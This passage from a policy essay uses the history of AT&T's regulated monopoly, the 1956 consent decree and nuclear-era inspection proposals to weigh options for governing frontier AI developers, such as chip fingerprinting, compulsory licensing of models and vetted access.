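But inspectors of AI might be able to check work they could not have followed in person. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of the data and code it used. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, rerun short stretches of the training and see whether the results matched. This could show, without 300 inspectors on site, that a company had described its training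 honestly. It would not show that the finished model was safe, and it would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were.

An agency could also use the "red light" without owning anything. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, proposed a treaty that would require countries to register even small clusters of advanced chips. An unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its use. Finding clusters that small would take extensive searching, and the consultants warned in 1946 that thorough inspection of a nation's whole industry would be unbearable.

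### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked for global cooperation on the pace of AI as well as coordination among American companies. Beijing has since agreed to talk about AI but has made no public commitment to slow down. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

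The US government was also not offering a slowdown for China to match. That same day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

A channel for discussing incidents is useful if an AI agent breaks into another country's systems and that country has to decide whether it is under attack. Governments can set one up without revealing their models or letting in inspectors, so they avoid the quarrel over who goes first that a limit on training would immediately cause. Agreeing to talks is a weak sign that either side would accept such a limit. Stalin agreed to a UN atomic commission in December 1945, four months after ordering the crash programme to build his own bomb.

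## How the Bell System worked as a regulated private monopoly

The consultants of 1946 wanted a single owner for dangerous atomic work because they feared rivalry between nations. About forty years earlier, Theodore Vail had wanted his company, AT&T, to own the whole American telephone network because rival companies did not connect their wires. He got most of what he asked for and in exchange accepted government control of AT&T's prices.

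### Vail's case for one system

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. AT&T tried to outbuild them. Annual growth in telephone connections rose from 6% to 20%, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). By 1902 companies were competing in more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people. AT&T's prices and profits fell, and by 1907 it had only about half the market.

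The Morgan banking interests took over the company that year and made Vail president. He stopped trying to outbuild the independents and offered to buy them. If an independent refused, AT&T offered to leave the town to it, provided it promised not to expand and connected to AT&T's long-distance lines.

Vail defended this as a service to the public. Customers of rival companies could not call each other, so a shopkeeper might need two telephones and two subscriptions, a nuisance that AT&T emphasized heavily in its advertising. Vail wanted every subscriber to be able to call every other and argued that only a single system could make this possible. Since a single company would face no competition on price, he dropped AT&T's long-standing opposition to rate regulation.

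A telephone is worth more when it reaches more people, which is a reason to connect networks, but companies can do that without merging. Having two telephones was a nuisance, but Janson and Yoo report that customers with both could typically reach five to ten times as many people as before competition, and paid less for the two than one had cost under the old monopoly.

The Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913 slowed Vail down. AT&T agreed to limit its acquisitions, open its long-distance lines, and sell its stake of about 30% in Western Union, the largest telegraph company, according to Broadband Breakfast. AT&T was settling an antitrust case, though President Wilson found it "very gratifying" that the company should volunteer these terms (Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*). In 1914 the Attorney General decided that the Commitment allowed competing local companies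 to merge. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*.

But Janson and Yoo think historians have underrated the Commitment. They put much of the blame for the monopoly's return on the federal government, which took over the telephone system in 1918.

### The year of federal control

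Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had been studying how to put the telephone system under the Post Office since 1913. In 1918 he warned Congress about enemy spies and a threatened telegraph strike, and the House approved a wartime takeover by 222 votes to 4. President Wilson had promised to use the power only if there was a strike. The union called off its strike, but six days after signing the resolution he took over the telephone and telegraph wires anyway.

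The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' employees to stay in the same jobs under the same managers, and in January 1919 he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Vail had left the terms of AT&T's contract to him, saying, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Under the contract, the government protected AT&T's usual dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes, allowed a generous 5.72% a year for depreciation and covered it against losses.

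Burleson also wanted a unified national system, so he told competing companies to merge wherever the public wanted it and the law allowed. He approved 34 such mergers. He appointed a committee of two to negotiate them. One member was Nathan Kingsbury, the AT&T vice president who had promised in 1913 to limit such deals.

Then he raised prices and added a charge for connecting a telephone. State regulators and customers were furious, and the government gave the system back at the end of July 1919. Keeping it would also have been expensive. A paper from the time, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued the Bell property at about $1.2 billion and predicted that the public would object mainly to the cost of buying it in wartime. John and Laborie add that the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone work, which relied on Bell engineers, improved the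 reputation of private management and so helped discredit government ownership.

During the twelve months of government control, AT&T's executives went on making most of the decisions, while Burleson got the blame for the prices. This shows that legal control is worth little to a government with no engineers or accountants of its own. Because the old managers stayed in place, the period provides little evidence about whether a permanent state telephone service would have worked.

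### Congress accepts the monopoly

The Willis–Graham Act of 1921 exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission, mainly a railway regulator, approved them. In 1934 Congress gave the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the job of regulating interstate telephone service and left the regulation of local service to the states. Companies had to file their prices and conditions in a public document called a tariff, and regulators could reject unreasonable prices or conditions. State commissions commonly protected the local company from competitors in its territory.

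In *Unnatural Monopoly*, Thierer (1994) uses this history to argue that government policy created and preserved the monopoly. He is right that the law contributed a lot to it. Whether a single company would have beaten its rivals without that help depends on what telephone service cost to provide.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce an amount Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

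C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing Q into two smaller amounts, Q₁ and Q₂. Economists call this property of costs subadditivity.

Suppose a network costs $90 million a year to maintain, regardless of how many customers it has, and each customer adds $20. One firm with a million customers spends $90 million + $20 million = $110 million. Two firms that split those customers evenly spend $100 million each, or $200 million in total. An uneven split also totals $200 million, because the second network adds $90 million however the customers are divided.

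The test gives a yes or no and doesn't measure how much more two firms would cost than one. If the market grows to 30 million customers, one firm spends $690 million and two spend $780 million, only $3 more per customer. The market is still a natural monopoly, but two competing firms would cost less if competition pushed the cost of serving a customer from $20 to below $17.

In this example the firm has economies of scale, meaning that its average cost falls as it grows. That is enough to pass the test with a single service, but not with several, because rivals can then divide up the services as well as the customers. Suppose that local service costs $50 million plus $1 per unit, that long-distance service costs the same, and that a firm offering both spends another $20 million coordinating them. The totals for 100 million units of each service are as follows.

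| Who provides the service | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One firm provides both | $320 million |
| Two firms each provide half of both | $440 million |
| One firm provides local service, another long-distance | $300 million |

The combined firm has large economies of scale, since doubling both services would raise its cost only from $320 million to $520 million, but two specialists would still be cheaper. If the combined firm instead saved $20 million by sharing buildings and switches, its cost would be $280 million, less than any alternative. Such savings from producing services together are called economies of scope. Bell's local and long-distance calls used the same telephones and the same wires to the house, but AT&T and its critics disagreed about how much this sharing saved.

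### How regulators set the price

Regulators controlled Bell's prices by rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company recover its costs and earn a set percentage on its invested capital:

allowed revenue = operating cost + rate × capital base

Operating cost includes wages, taxes and each year's depreciation. The capital base is what the company has invested in plant, less the depreciation already charged. If a company has annual operating costs of $600 million, a capital base of $1 billion and an allowed rate of return of 7.5%, it may collect $600 million + 0.075 × $1 billion = $675 million a year. With five million customers, the average bill is $135 a year. The 7.5% rate is realistic, since the FCC allowed AT&T between 7% and 7.5% on interstate service in 1967.

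Prices stay fixed between reviews, so a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the regulator resets its prices. This delay encouraged Bell to be efficient, although the pricing formula also encouraged it to spend.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson explained why a company whose allowed profit is a percentage of its investment would buy too much equipment. Suppose the regulator allows a return of 7.5% and the company can raise money at 6%. If the company buys another $100 million of equipment, its allowed revenue rises by $7.5 million, on top of depreciation. Its investors require $6 million of that, and the other $1.5 million is extra profit, even if the equipment does nothing useful. If the company hires more staff instead, it recovers only their wages. It will therefore use machines where people would be cheaper. The incentive disappears if the regulator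 sets the allowed rate equal to the true cost of capital. Economists who looked for the effect in electricity companies in the 1970s got mixed results, so its size at Bell is uncertain.

Bell had a second reason to buy equipment. Most of it came from Western Electric, which AT&T owned and whose prices no commission set. If Western Electric overcharged a local Bell company, AT&T kept the profit on the sale, and the local company earned its allowed return on the inflated price. In 1930, in the Chicago case that Lilienthal worked on, the Supreme Court told the lower court to find out what Western Electric's goods cost to make and what it earned on them. AT&T used to reply that outside manufacturers charged more, which was probably true, but they also sold far less because the Bell companies seldom bought from them.

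The formula also left regulators to decide which customers should pay. A wire to a house carries both local and long-distance calls, and no calculation can show how much of its cost belongs to each. Regulators gradually shifted more of the cost to long-distance callers. By 1981, interstate calls made up about 8% of local line use, but charges for them covered about a quarter of the lines' fixed costs. *Organization and Competition in Telecommunications* (Marvel, 1987) describes regulation as a system of taxes and subsidies, in which long-distance charges paid for local service that everyone could get. The subsidy was popular, but it kept long-distance prices so far above cost that newcomers such as MCI could profitably undercut them.

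Cross-subsidy could also hurt competitors. A company with a monopoly in one service and rivals in another can charge its monopoly customers for costs that belong to the competitive service, then undercut its rivals. A regulator would have to trace shared costs through the company's accounts to catch this.

AT&T kept those accounts, and the FCC could question the figures but had few people who could produce better ones. The commission investigated the company extensively in the late 1930s. For most of the next three decades, it settled long-distance rates through informal talks, and it did not open a full formal inquiry into them until 1965.

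### The dispute over Bell's costs

AT&T defended itself against the 1974 lawsuit partly by claiming to be a natural monopoly, which would have made a breakup wasteful. Its expert witness Laurits Christensen assembled cost figures for the Bell System, treated all telephone service as a single product, and estimated that the system had large economies of scale. The Justice Department hired two economists, David Evans and James Heckman, to respond to his analysis.

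In *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function*, Evans and Heckman (1984) treated local and long-distance service as separate outputs. They used 31 yearly observations, from 1947 to 1977, of Bell's total cost, its output of each service, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and an index of technology. To these data they fitted a translog function, a flexible formula in which the logarithm of cost depends on the logarithms of the other variables, their squares and their products. They then divided each year's output between two imaginary firms in various proportions and used the formula to estimate what the two firms would have spent.

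Evans and Heckman estimated that two firms could have done Bell's work at lower cost than Bell did alone. For 1961, every split they tried saved between 8% and 25%. The best split saved 13% in 1958 and 59% in 1976, and in most years after 1961 the result was statistically significant. They concluded that Bell was not a natural monopoly. But it is hard to believe that splitting a telephone company in two would save more than half its costs, and an estimate that large suggests that the formula was extrapolated too far.

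Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, fitted the same formula to the same published figures using goal programming. They placed the cost curve on or just below every observation, rather than through the middle as an ordinary regression does, because in economic theory the curve describes a fully efficient firm and anything above it is waste. With this method, one firm was cheaper in all 20 years they tested. Even the least costly division would have added 11% to costs in 1958 and 86% in 1974. They did not call this decisive, and argued mainly that governments should not base a large decision on one discipline's methods.

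In a reply that Charnes and colleagues reprinted, Evans and Heckman argued that the disagreement had little to do with the fitting method, because the two teams had made different assumptions. Evans and Heckman required the formula to explain both total cost and how spending was divided among capital, labour and materials. Unlike Charnes and colleagues, they also corrected for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's error to carry over into the next. Charnes and colleagues said that errors they had found in the published figures kept them from imposing the spending shares exactly. Evans and Heckman answered that their own shares were correct and that the remaining errors were trivial.

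Evans and Heckman then reran the estimates to see which assumptions mattered. When they dropped both the spending shares and the correction, their regression also favoured one firm, by as much as 625% in 1976, but the errors were too wide for the figure to mean anything. When they put back only the correction, two firms were cheaper in every year, by between 51% and 77%. Charnes and colleagues' own earlier estimate, which used the right spending shares, favoured two firms from 1962 onwards.

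The answer could flip so easily because the data contained so little information. The formula had 21 numbers to be estimated from 31 years of data, and over those years output, wages and technology had nearly all risen together. Nobody had ever observed a Bell System half the size with the technology of 1977, or one that offered only long-distance calls. The costs of these hypothetical companies had to be estimated from the formula, and small changes in its assumptions changed the estimates enormously.

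Beresteanu proves a general version of this point in *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry*. Without assuming a particular formula for costs, a researcher can test for subadditivity only at outputs at least twice the smallest observed. The test splits output between two hypothetical firms, and at lower outputs one of them would be smaller than any real firm. Testing for economies of scope requires data on firms that sell only one of the services. Beresteanu also notes that Lars-Hendrik Röller used the same Bell data in 1990 with a different formula and reached the opposite conclusion from Evans and Heckman.

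Evans and Heckman admitted that without added assumptions the Bell data could not settle whether Bell was a natural monopoly. They pointed out that AT&T had claimed it was and so had to prove it. That was a good answer in court, but it did not show that the claim was false.

Later researchers studied local telephone companies, whose differences in size provide more information than one company's history. Shin and Ying (1992), in *Unnatural Monopolies in Local Telephone*, studied 58 of them in the years before the breakup. They found that costs were "definitely not subadditive" and therefore doubted that the whole Bell System had been a natural monopoly. Wilson and Zhou (2001), in *Telecommunications deregulation and subadditive costs*, used similar variables for 66 companies after the breakup and found that costs were subadditive. Sung and Gort (2000), in *Economies of Scale and Natural Monopoly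 in the U.S. Local Telephone Industry*, found marked economies of scale only among small companies, which may partly explain the conflict.

| Study | Data | Method | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Heckman | Bell System, 1947–77 | Translog regression | Two firms |
| Charnes and colleagues | Bell System, 1947–77 | Translog curve on or below all observed costs | One firm |
| Röller | Bell System, 1947–77 | A different cost formula | One firm |
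| Shin and Ying | 58 local companies before the breakup | Subadditivity test across companies | Several firms |
| Wilson and Zhou | 66 local companies, 1988–95 | Subadditivity test across companies | One firm |
| Sung and Gort | Local companies | Translog regression | One firm, mainly at small sizes |

The studies of local companies are also limited, because most of these companies had a territory to themselves. Comparing a large company with a small one shows what neighbouring companies would save by merging. It is much less useful for estimating the cost of running a second set of wires down the same street, which local competition would have required at the time. Shin and Ying's result is therefore better evidence against one national company than against one company per town.

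### What the monopoly delivered and what it blocked

About 35% of American households had a telephone in 1920 and 37% in 1940. The share then rose to 62% in 1950, 78% in 1960 and 90% in 1970. Cheap local service must have helped, but so did rising incomes. Sweden, where a state agency ran the telephone system, had almost as many telephones per person. The monopoly did worst in the countryside. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 39% in 1920 to 25% in 1940, and in 1949 Congress began to offer rural telephone companies cheap federal loans.

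Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon worked out the mathematical theory of information there in 1948. Telephone customers paid for much of this research through their bills, because the local companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue and regulators usually counted the fee as an operating cost. AT&T could afford research that might take decades to pay off because no competitor could take its customers. Outsiders also benefited, particularly after the 1956 decree opened Bell's patents. A competitive industry would probably have spent less on basic research, though nobody can say which inventions would have come later or not at all.

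The same security let AT&T keep other companies' inventions off its network. Its tariffs let customers attach only equipment that AT&T supplied to their telephones. This ruled out products such as the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it, and in 1948 the manufacturer complained to the FCC.

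The FCC took seven years to decide, then sided with AT&T, reasoning that the cup made the speaker harder to hear at the other end. In November 1956 a federal appeals court overturned the decision. The judges said that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that AT&T had no right to forbid something that helped the user and harmed nobody else. AT&T then allowed the cup but kept its ban on most electrical attachments until the FCC struck down the ban in 1968.

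The cup was a trivial product, but the same rule also covered answering machines and the modems that connect computers over telephone lines. AT&T had a valid safety argument, since a badly made electrical device can injure repair workers or disturb other people's calls. The FCC dealt with that danger in the 1970s by letting any manufacturer sell equipment that met published technical standards.

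## The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents and confined its business

On January 14, 1949, three weeks after the maker of the Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC, the Justice Department also challenged Bell's monopoly, suing AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act. Holmes Baldridge, who ran the case, had been chief counsel in the 1930s investigation of Bell and later called the lawsuit largely his personal project, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*.

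Western Electric made more than 90% of American telephone equipment because the local Bell companies bought from it. The Justice Department wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would be split into three competing manufacturers, and wanted the Bell companies to buy equipment through competitive bidding. It also accused Bell of refusing patent licences to keep competitors out. AT&T could point to a California inquiry that had just found Western Electric's prices 45% below the average of independent manufacturers, though the independents sold far less.

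### Bell takes over a weapons laboratory

Four months later, another part of the government asked AT&T to run the Sandia laboratory in Albuquerque, which assembled atomic bombs and made parts for them. The University of California ran Sandia as an offshoot of Los Alamos and wanted to give it up, because its regents thought an academic institution should not make weapons in peacetime. Mervin Kelly, a senior executive at Bell Labs, studied the laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission and agreed that it needed industrial management. Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, then recommended the Bell System and sent President Truman draft letters to sign. Truman wrote to AT&T on May 13 that it had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest".

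AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that the Commission wanted Bell because its research laboratory and factory worked as one, while the Justice Department was suing to separate them. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) reconstructs the negotiations from letters and memos. Wilson asked for assurance that nobody would use the Sandia contract against AT&T in court. On June 6, Justice Department officials told the Commission's lawyers that they saw no antitrust reason to avoid hiring AT&T. Lilienthal also raised the matter with Truman. According to Wilson's own note, Lilienthal then "indicated in an indirect way" that the Justice Department had no plan to press the suit. AT&T accepted the contract on July 1 and took no fee or profit.

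Furman wrote this history for Sandia while AT&T still ran the laboratory, and she stresses the company's patriotism. The note shows that AT&T and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission discussed the lawsuit while they were negotiating over a weapons laboratory. It doesn't prove a bargain, because it records a hint from an official who had no authority over the Justice Department, which did not drop the case.

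### The Defense Department intervenes

The lawsuit moved slowly, and the government did not ask for AT&T's documents until the autumn of 1951. In February 1952 Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended. The Attorney General refused, according to Judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, which relies on a later congressional investigation. The court record shows no activity between the 1951 order on documents and April 1953, so AT&T still got much of the delay it wanted.

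After President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, AT&T tried again. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. That June, AT&T's general counsel talked to Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a judicial conference in West Virginia. The counsel wrote eight months later that Brownell had said AT&T could easily find practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business.

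Soon afterwards Charles Wilson, Lovett's successor at the Defense Department, sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had prepared. The letter, delivered by hand, said that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

In June 1954 AT&T gave the Justice Department a list of acceptable concessions, and patent licensing was the only major one. The department accepted the general outline in December 1955. A judge approved the settlement on January 24, 1956, after a brief hearing. No witness had testified in seven years. A House subcommittee investigated the decree and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit".

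Because the government depended on Bell, AT&T had advocates within the government who could make a national security argument that antitrust lawyers were poorly placed to verify. But this did not fully protect the company. Truman's Justice Department refused to suspend the case during the Korean War, and AT&T got its settlement only after an administration less interested in antitrust took over. The Justice Department also obtained a breakup in 1982 despite renewed objections from the military.

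The same problem could arise with an AI company whose models the armed forces use. Much would depend on whether they had an alternative. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic in 2026 because it had three other suppliers, whereas no other company in 1953 could offer Bell's combination of research, manufacturing and a national network. The Air Force also relied on AT&T and Western Electric for the telephone circuits of the air defence system, under contracts that Time reported were worth $240 million a year.

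### What AT&T gave up

| What the government sought in 1949 | What it got in 1956 |
|---|---|
| Sale of Western Electric and its division into three | AT&T kept it, but it could make only the types of equipment that Bell used |
| Competitive bidding for Bell's equipment | Western Electric remained the Bell companies' supplier and had to keep proper cost accounts |
| Patent licences for all applicants | Free licences for existing patents, with some exceptions, and reasonable royalties for later ones |
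| No ban on other businesses among its main demands | AT&T could sell only regulated communications services, with a few exceptions |

The licensing terms answered the charge that Bell used patents to exclude competitors, and gave the Justice Department something to announce. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse got no free licences because they already exchanged patents with Bell. Other applicants had to offer to license their own patents to AT&T at a reasonable fee, Broadcasting Telecasting reported. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981), a ruling on the decree, describes royalties as the rule and free licences as a narrow exception. That was a fair description by then, since patents lasted 17 years and all those from before the decree had expired.

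Barnes thought that confining Bell to the regulated telephone business would be enough to keep it from charging excessive prices or excluding other suppliers. Regulators could limit what AT&T charged for telephone calls, but not for computers. The restriction also kept AT&T from using telephone revenue to subsidise a computer business. It did not apply to work for the federal government, so Western Electric could continue making weapons systems for the armed forces.

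Investors did not think AT&T had given up much. Its shares rose about 11% relative to the Dow Jones index in early 1954, as a settlement became likely, and hardly moved in response to the decree. A spokesman said the lost royalties would have no significant effect on future revenues, according to History News Network's *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley*. Still, in 1955, with the terms largely settled, Bell began delaying its pending patents at the patent office so that they would be granted after the cut-off date and earn royalties.

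### What other inventors did with the patents

The decree released 7,820 patents, 1.3% of those in force in the United States. About 42% of them were mainly useful in telephone and telegraph equipment. The rest covered fields such as electronics and measuring instruments, in which Bell had done research but sold little or nothing.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether other companies invented more as a result. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use, so the researchers counted other companies' citations of Bell's patents. They focused on the 4,731 patents published before 1949, because the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents that belonged to others, came from the same year and technical class, and had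 received the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

Citations of both groups fell after 1954, as they normally do when patents age, but those of Bell's patents fell less.

| Average citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

If citations to Bell's patents had fallen by as much as citations to the matched patents, Bell's would have averaged 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year in the second period. They averaged 0.135, or 17% more, which amounts to about 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents. Watzinger and colleagues value the new inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives $5.8 billion for the published version. Both figures are upper limits because they rest on the assumption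 that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Inventors and companies that had first applied for a patent less than ten years earlier and held fewer than ten patents cited Bell's patents 32% more than expected, compared with 6% more for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1–6% of sales and preferred to exchange licences, which was hard for small companies with few patents to offer in return.

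In telephone equipment there was almost no increase. A newcomer could now use Bell's inventions to make a better telephone, but the local Bell companies would not buy it or let customers connect it. In other industries, Bell owned the technology but did not control the customers. Barnes had foreseen this in May 1954, when he said that compulsory licensing would be "only good window dressing" in the telephone business because Western Electric's position was already too strong.

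### How far to trust the result

Citations by RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and ITT strongly support the study. These companies gained nothing from the free licences because they already had arrangements with Bell. If Bell's patents had simply covered unusually promising fields, the four should also have cited them more after 1954, but they didn't. Former Bell employees did not drive the increase either, because their citations of Bell's patents fell relative to the matched patents.

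The timing is less convincing, because citations in the 2017 draft start rising in 1955, before the licences were free. AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, but newspapers first mentioned a settlement in May 1955, so companies would have had to act quickly on incomplete news. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version dates the rise to 1956, which fits the decree better.

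Watzinger and colleagues also claim more broadly that other companies' patenting rose by about a quarter in the technical fields where Bell had patents, and kept growing after 1960. But that rise began in 1953, before AT&T had offered anything. Bell had probably patented in fields that were about to grow anyway, or its earlier licensing was already having some effect.

The study's main estimate cannot show that the decree created the transistor industry, though it is sometimes cited for that claim, because Bell's first transistor patents date from 1950 and fall outside the sample. Bell had also begun licensing the transistor widely in 1952, four years before the decree. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit. He may have been right that Bell licensed freely because it feared losing, in which case the threat of a breakup did more for the transistor than the 1956 settlement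 did.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of invention. Patent examiners add some of them, and a list of free patents may lead inventors to cite work they would otherwise have used without citing. The study shows that licences did not help in telephone equipment while Bell controlled the customers, but it can't show how much a breakup in 1956 would have helped. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 keeps the main finding of a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

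The decree was also not a test of how companies respond when they expect to have to give away their future inventions. Most of the research behind the free patents was years old, and Bell could still charge for new patents. As a regulated monopoly, it could also recover research costs from telephone customers. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960.

### Compulsory licences for AI

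A court or Congress could require AI developers to license their methods, their models or both. The methods are closer to what Bell licensed in 1956, but developers keep most of the important training methods secret instead of patenting them. An order that covered only patents would therefore achieve little. An effective order would have to force companies to disclose those secrets.

The 1956 decree also let companies that licensed a Bell patent pay for manufacturing drawings, specifications and test requirements, but only if the companies were based in the United States and free of foreign control. Watzinger and colleagues report a weaker effect among foreign companies, which could use the patents but did not get this help. This suggests that know-how mattered, and the government restricted access to it more than access to the patents.

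Even complete instructions for training a frontier model would be of little use to a company that couldn't afford the chips. A small company would gain much more from the finished weights, which it could adapt and run on rented machines. Since newcomers accounted for most of the extra inventions that followed the 1956 decree, licensing weights would probably be more effective than licensing training instructions.

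Licences to hold a model's weights would also be far more dangerous than patent licences. A patent is public and by law must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, so the 1956 decree mostly gave people permission to use what they could already read. With a licence to hold weights, others get a working system that nobody outside the company had before. If that system turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, a court can't recover the copies by cancelling the licence.

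Licensing only older models, as the decree freed only older patents, would protect developers' income better than it would protect the public. A year-old model may have lost most of its commercial value but still be able to help an attacker. Developers would also have a reason to time their releases around the cut-off date, much as Bell delayed its patents.

Payment for licences matters more for AI than it did for Bell. Bell's telephone customers covered its research costs, but an AI developer must earn back the cost of a model before a better one replaces it. Free licences for current models would discourage developers from training new ones. That would defeat the purpose of a remedy meant to increase invention, though some people would welcome it on safety grounds. Under the decree, a court set the royalty when the two sides could not agree. For an AI model, the court would have to decide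 how much of the developer's spending on failed experiments the royalty should cover.

### Barring developers from selling applications

The ban on other businesses has a more direct counterpart in the AI Now Institute's proposal to keep model companies out of related markets. A company that sells access to its model and also sells, say, a programming assistant competes with its own customers. It can give its own assistant the newest model first, or charge rivals so much for access that they cannot match its price. The proposal would remove the company's opportunity to favor its own products, as the decree did for Bell.

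The line between what Bell could and could not sell became harder to draw every year. By 1980 a computer terminal might be part of the telephone network, and the FCC and the Justice Department disagreed about whether the decree let AT&T sell one. Biunno decided that it did, and illustrated the difficulty with smoke alarms. AT&T might be allowed to sell an alarm that called the fire station, since that was communication, but might not be allowed to sell one that only made a noise. A similar ban on AI developers would immediately raise the same kind of question. A chatbot is an application, but it is also little more than a model with a text box, and a model that can operate a computer does the work of many separate programs.

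Watzinger and colleagues find that Bell responded to the ban by moving its research towards telecommunications, the one business still open to it. An AI company barred from applications would likewise have reason to put more of its money into models, which would be counterproductive if frontier models are the main source of danger.

The FCC had chosen a milder rule for AT&T's terminals. AT&T had to sell them through a separate company with its own officers, marketing and software, and that company could use the network only on the same terms as everyone else. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's application business would have to buy access to the model at the published price and get new versions on the same day as its competitors. This would stop open favouritism, but the developer could still charge everybody a high price, because its model business would gain whatever its application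 business lost by paying it.

### Licensing to vetted users

One option between secrecy and releasing the weights is to require a developer to answer requests from qualified customers while keeping the weights on guarded machines. The developer could keep records, limit how much each customer used and cut off anyone who broke the rules. The Atomic Energy Commission lent fissile material on similar principles. It could recall the material, and it never lent enough for a bomb. Access to a model is easier to withdraw than plutonium, but the developer cannot take back instructions the model has already given, and a customer may have used its answers to train a rival model.

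Some customers would need more than a model's answers. A hospital might be unable to send patient records to another company, and safety researchers may need to examine the weights. Both could use a copy in a data centre run by an approved operator, but every additional copy gives thieves another target.

Vetting also conflicts with the main principle of the 1956 licences, that Bell could not choose who got one. A developer that did the vetting could turn away a competitor and call it a safety decision. An outside body would therefore have to publish the criteria and hear appeals. It would need to be quick, because a start-up that waits a year for approval may run out of money.

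Newcomers responded most strongly to Bell's free licences, and they would find vetting hardest because a new company or a lone inventor lacks a large bank's compliance department and long record. One solution is to vet only the customers who want dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software, and give everyone else a version that refuses such requests. Most start-ups would then need no approval. But users can sometimes trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, so the public version would have to be safe even when its refusals failed.

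## How the 1984 breakup was done and what followed

The 1956 decree left the Bell System intact. Starting in 1968, the FCC let competitors in at the edges of the network, but it could not make AT&T treat them fairly, and the Justice Department based its next lawsuit on that failure.

### Competitors at the edge of the network

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a cradle that connected a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone, so ranchers and oil workers could take calls in the field. AT&T told customers the device broke its rules. In the *Carterfone* decision of June 1968, the FCC struck those rules down and let customers attach any device that did not harm the network.

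AT&T then required customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective box that only AT&T supplied. Some experts, including a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, thought the box was necessary. But Greene, the judge who later tried the case, heard evidence that AT&T demanded it for harmless devices, supplied it late and did not require it for identical equipment of its own. The FCC eventually let customers connect certified equipment without the box. The network kept working, and at trial AT&T could not prove any damage.

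Competitors also gained an opening in long-distance service. In August 1969 the FCC voted four to three to let a small company, Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), build a radio link between Chicago and St. Louis for businesses that wanted private lines. MCI still needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers' offices. AT&T refused to connect some services, such as lines that gave a business a local number in a distant city, until the FCC ordered it to do so in 1974.

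AT&T accused MCI of "creamskimming". AT&T charged the same rate for the same distance everywhere, so revenue from busy routes subsidised quiet ones, and a newcomer could undercut it by serving only the busy routes. AT&T said that it could have competed by pricing each route separately, but that it thought the FCC wanted average rates. Greene was not persuaded, because the FCC had never forbidden separate prices and had clearly favoured competition by the mid-1970s.

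In 1975 MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC tried to stop this, but a federal appeals court overruled it and in 1978 confirmed that AT&T had to connect the calls. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), an army officer's study of the breakup, reports that even then MCI's customers needed push-button telephones and had to dial up to 22 digits.

Two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law against it. They blamed the FCC's organisation and budget, and the difficulty of getting information from AT&T.

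### The theory of the lawsuit

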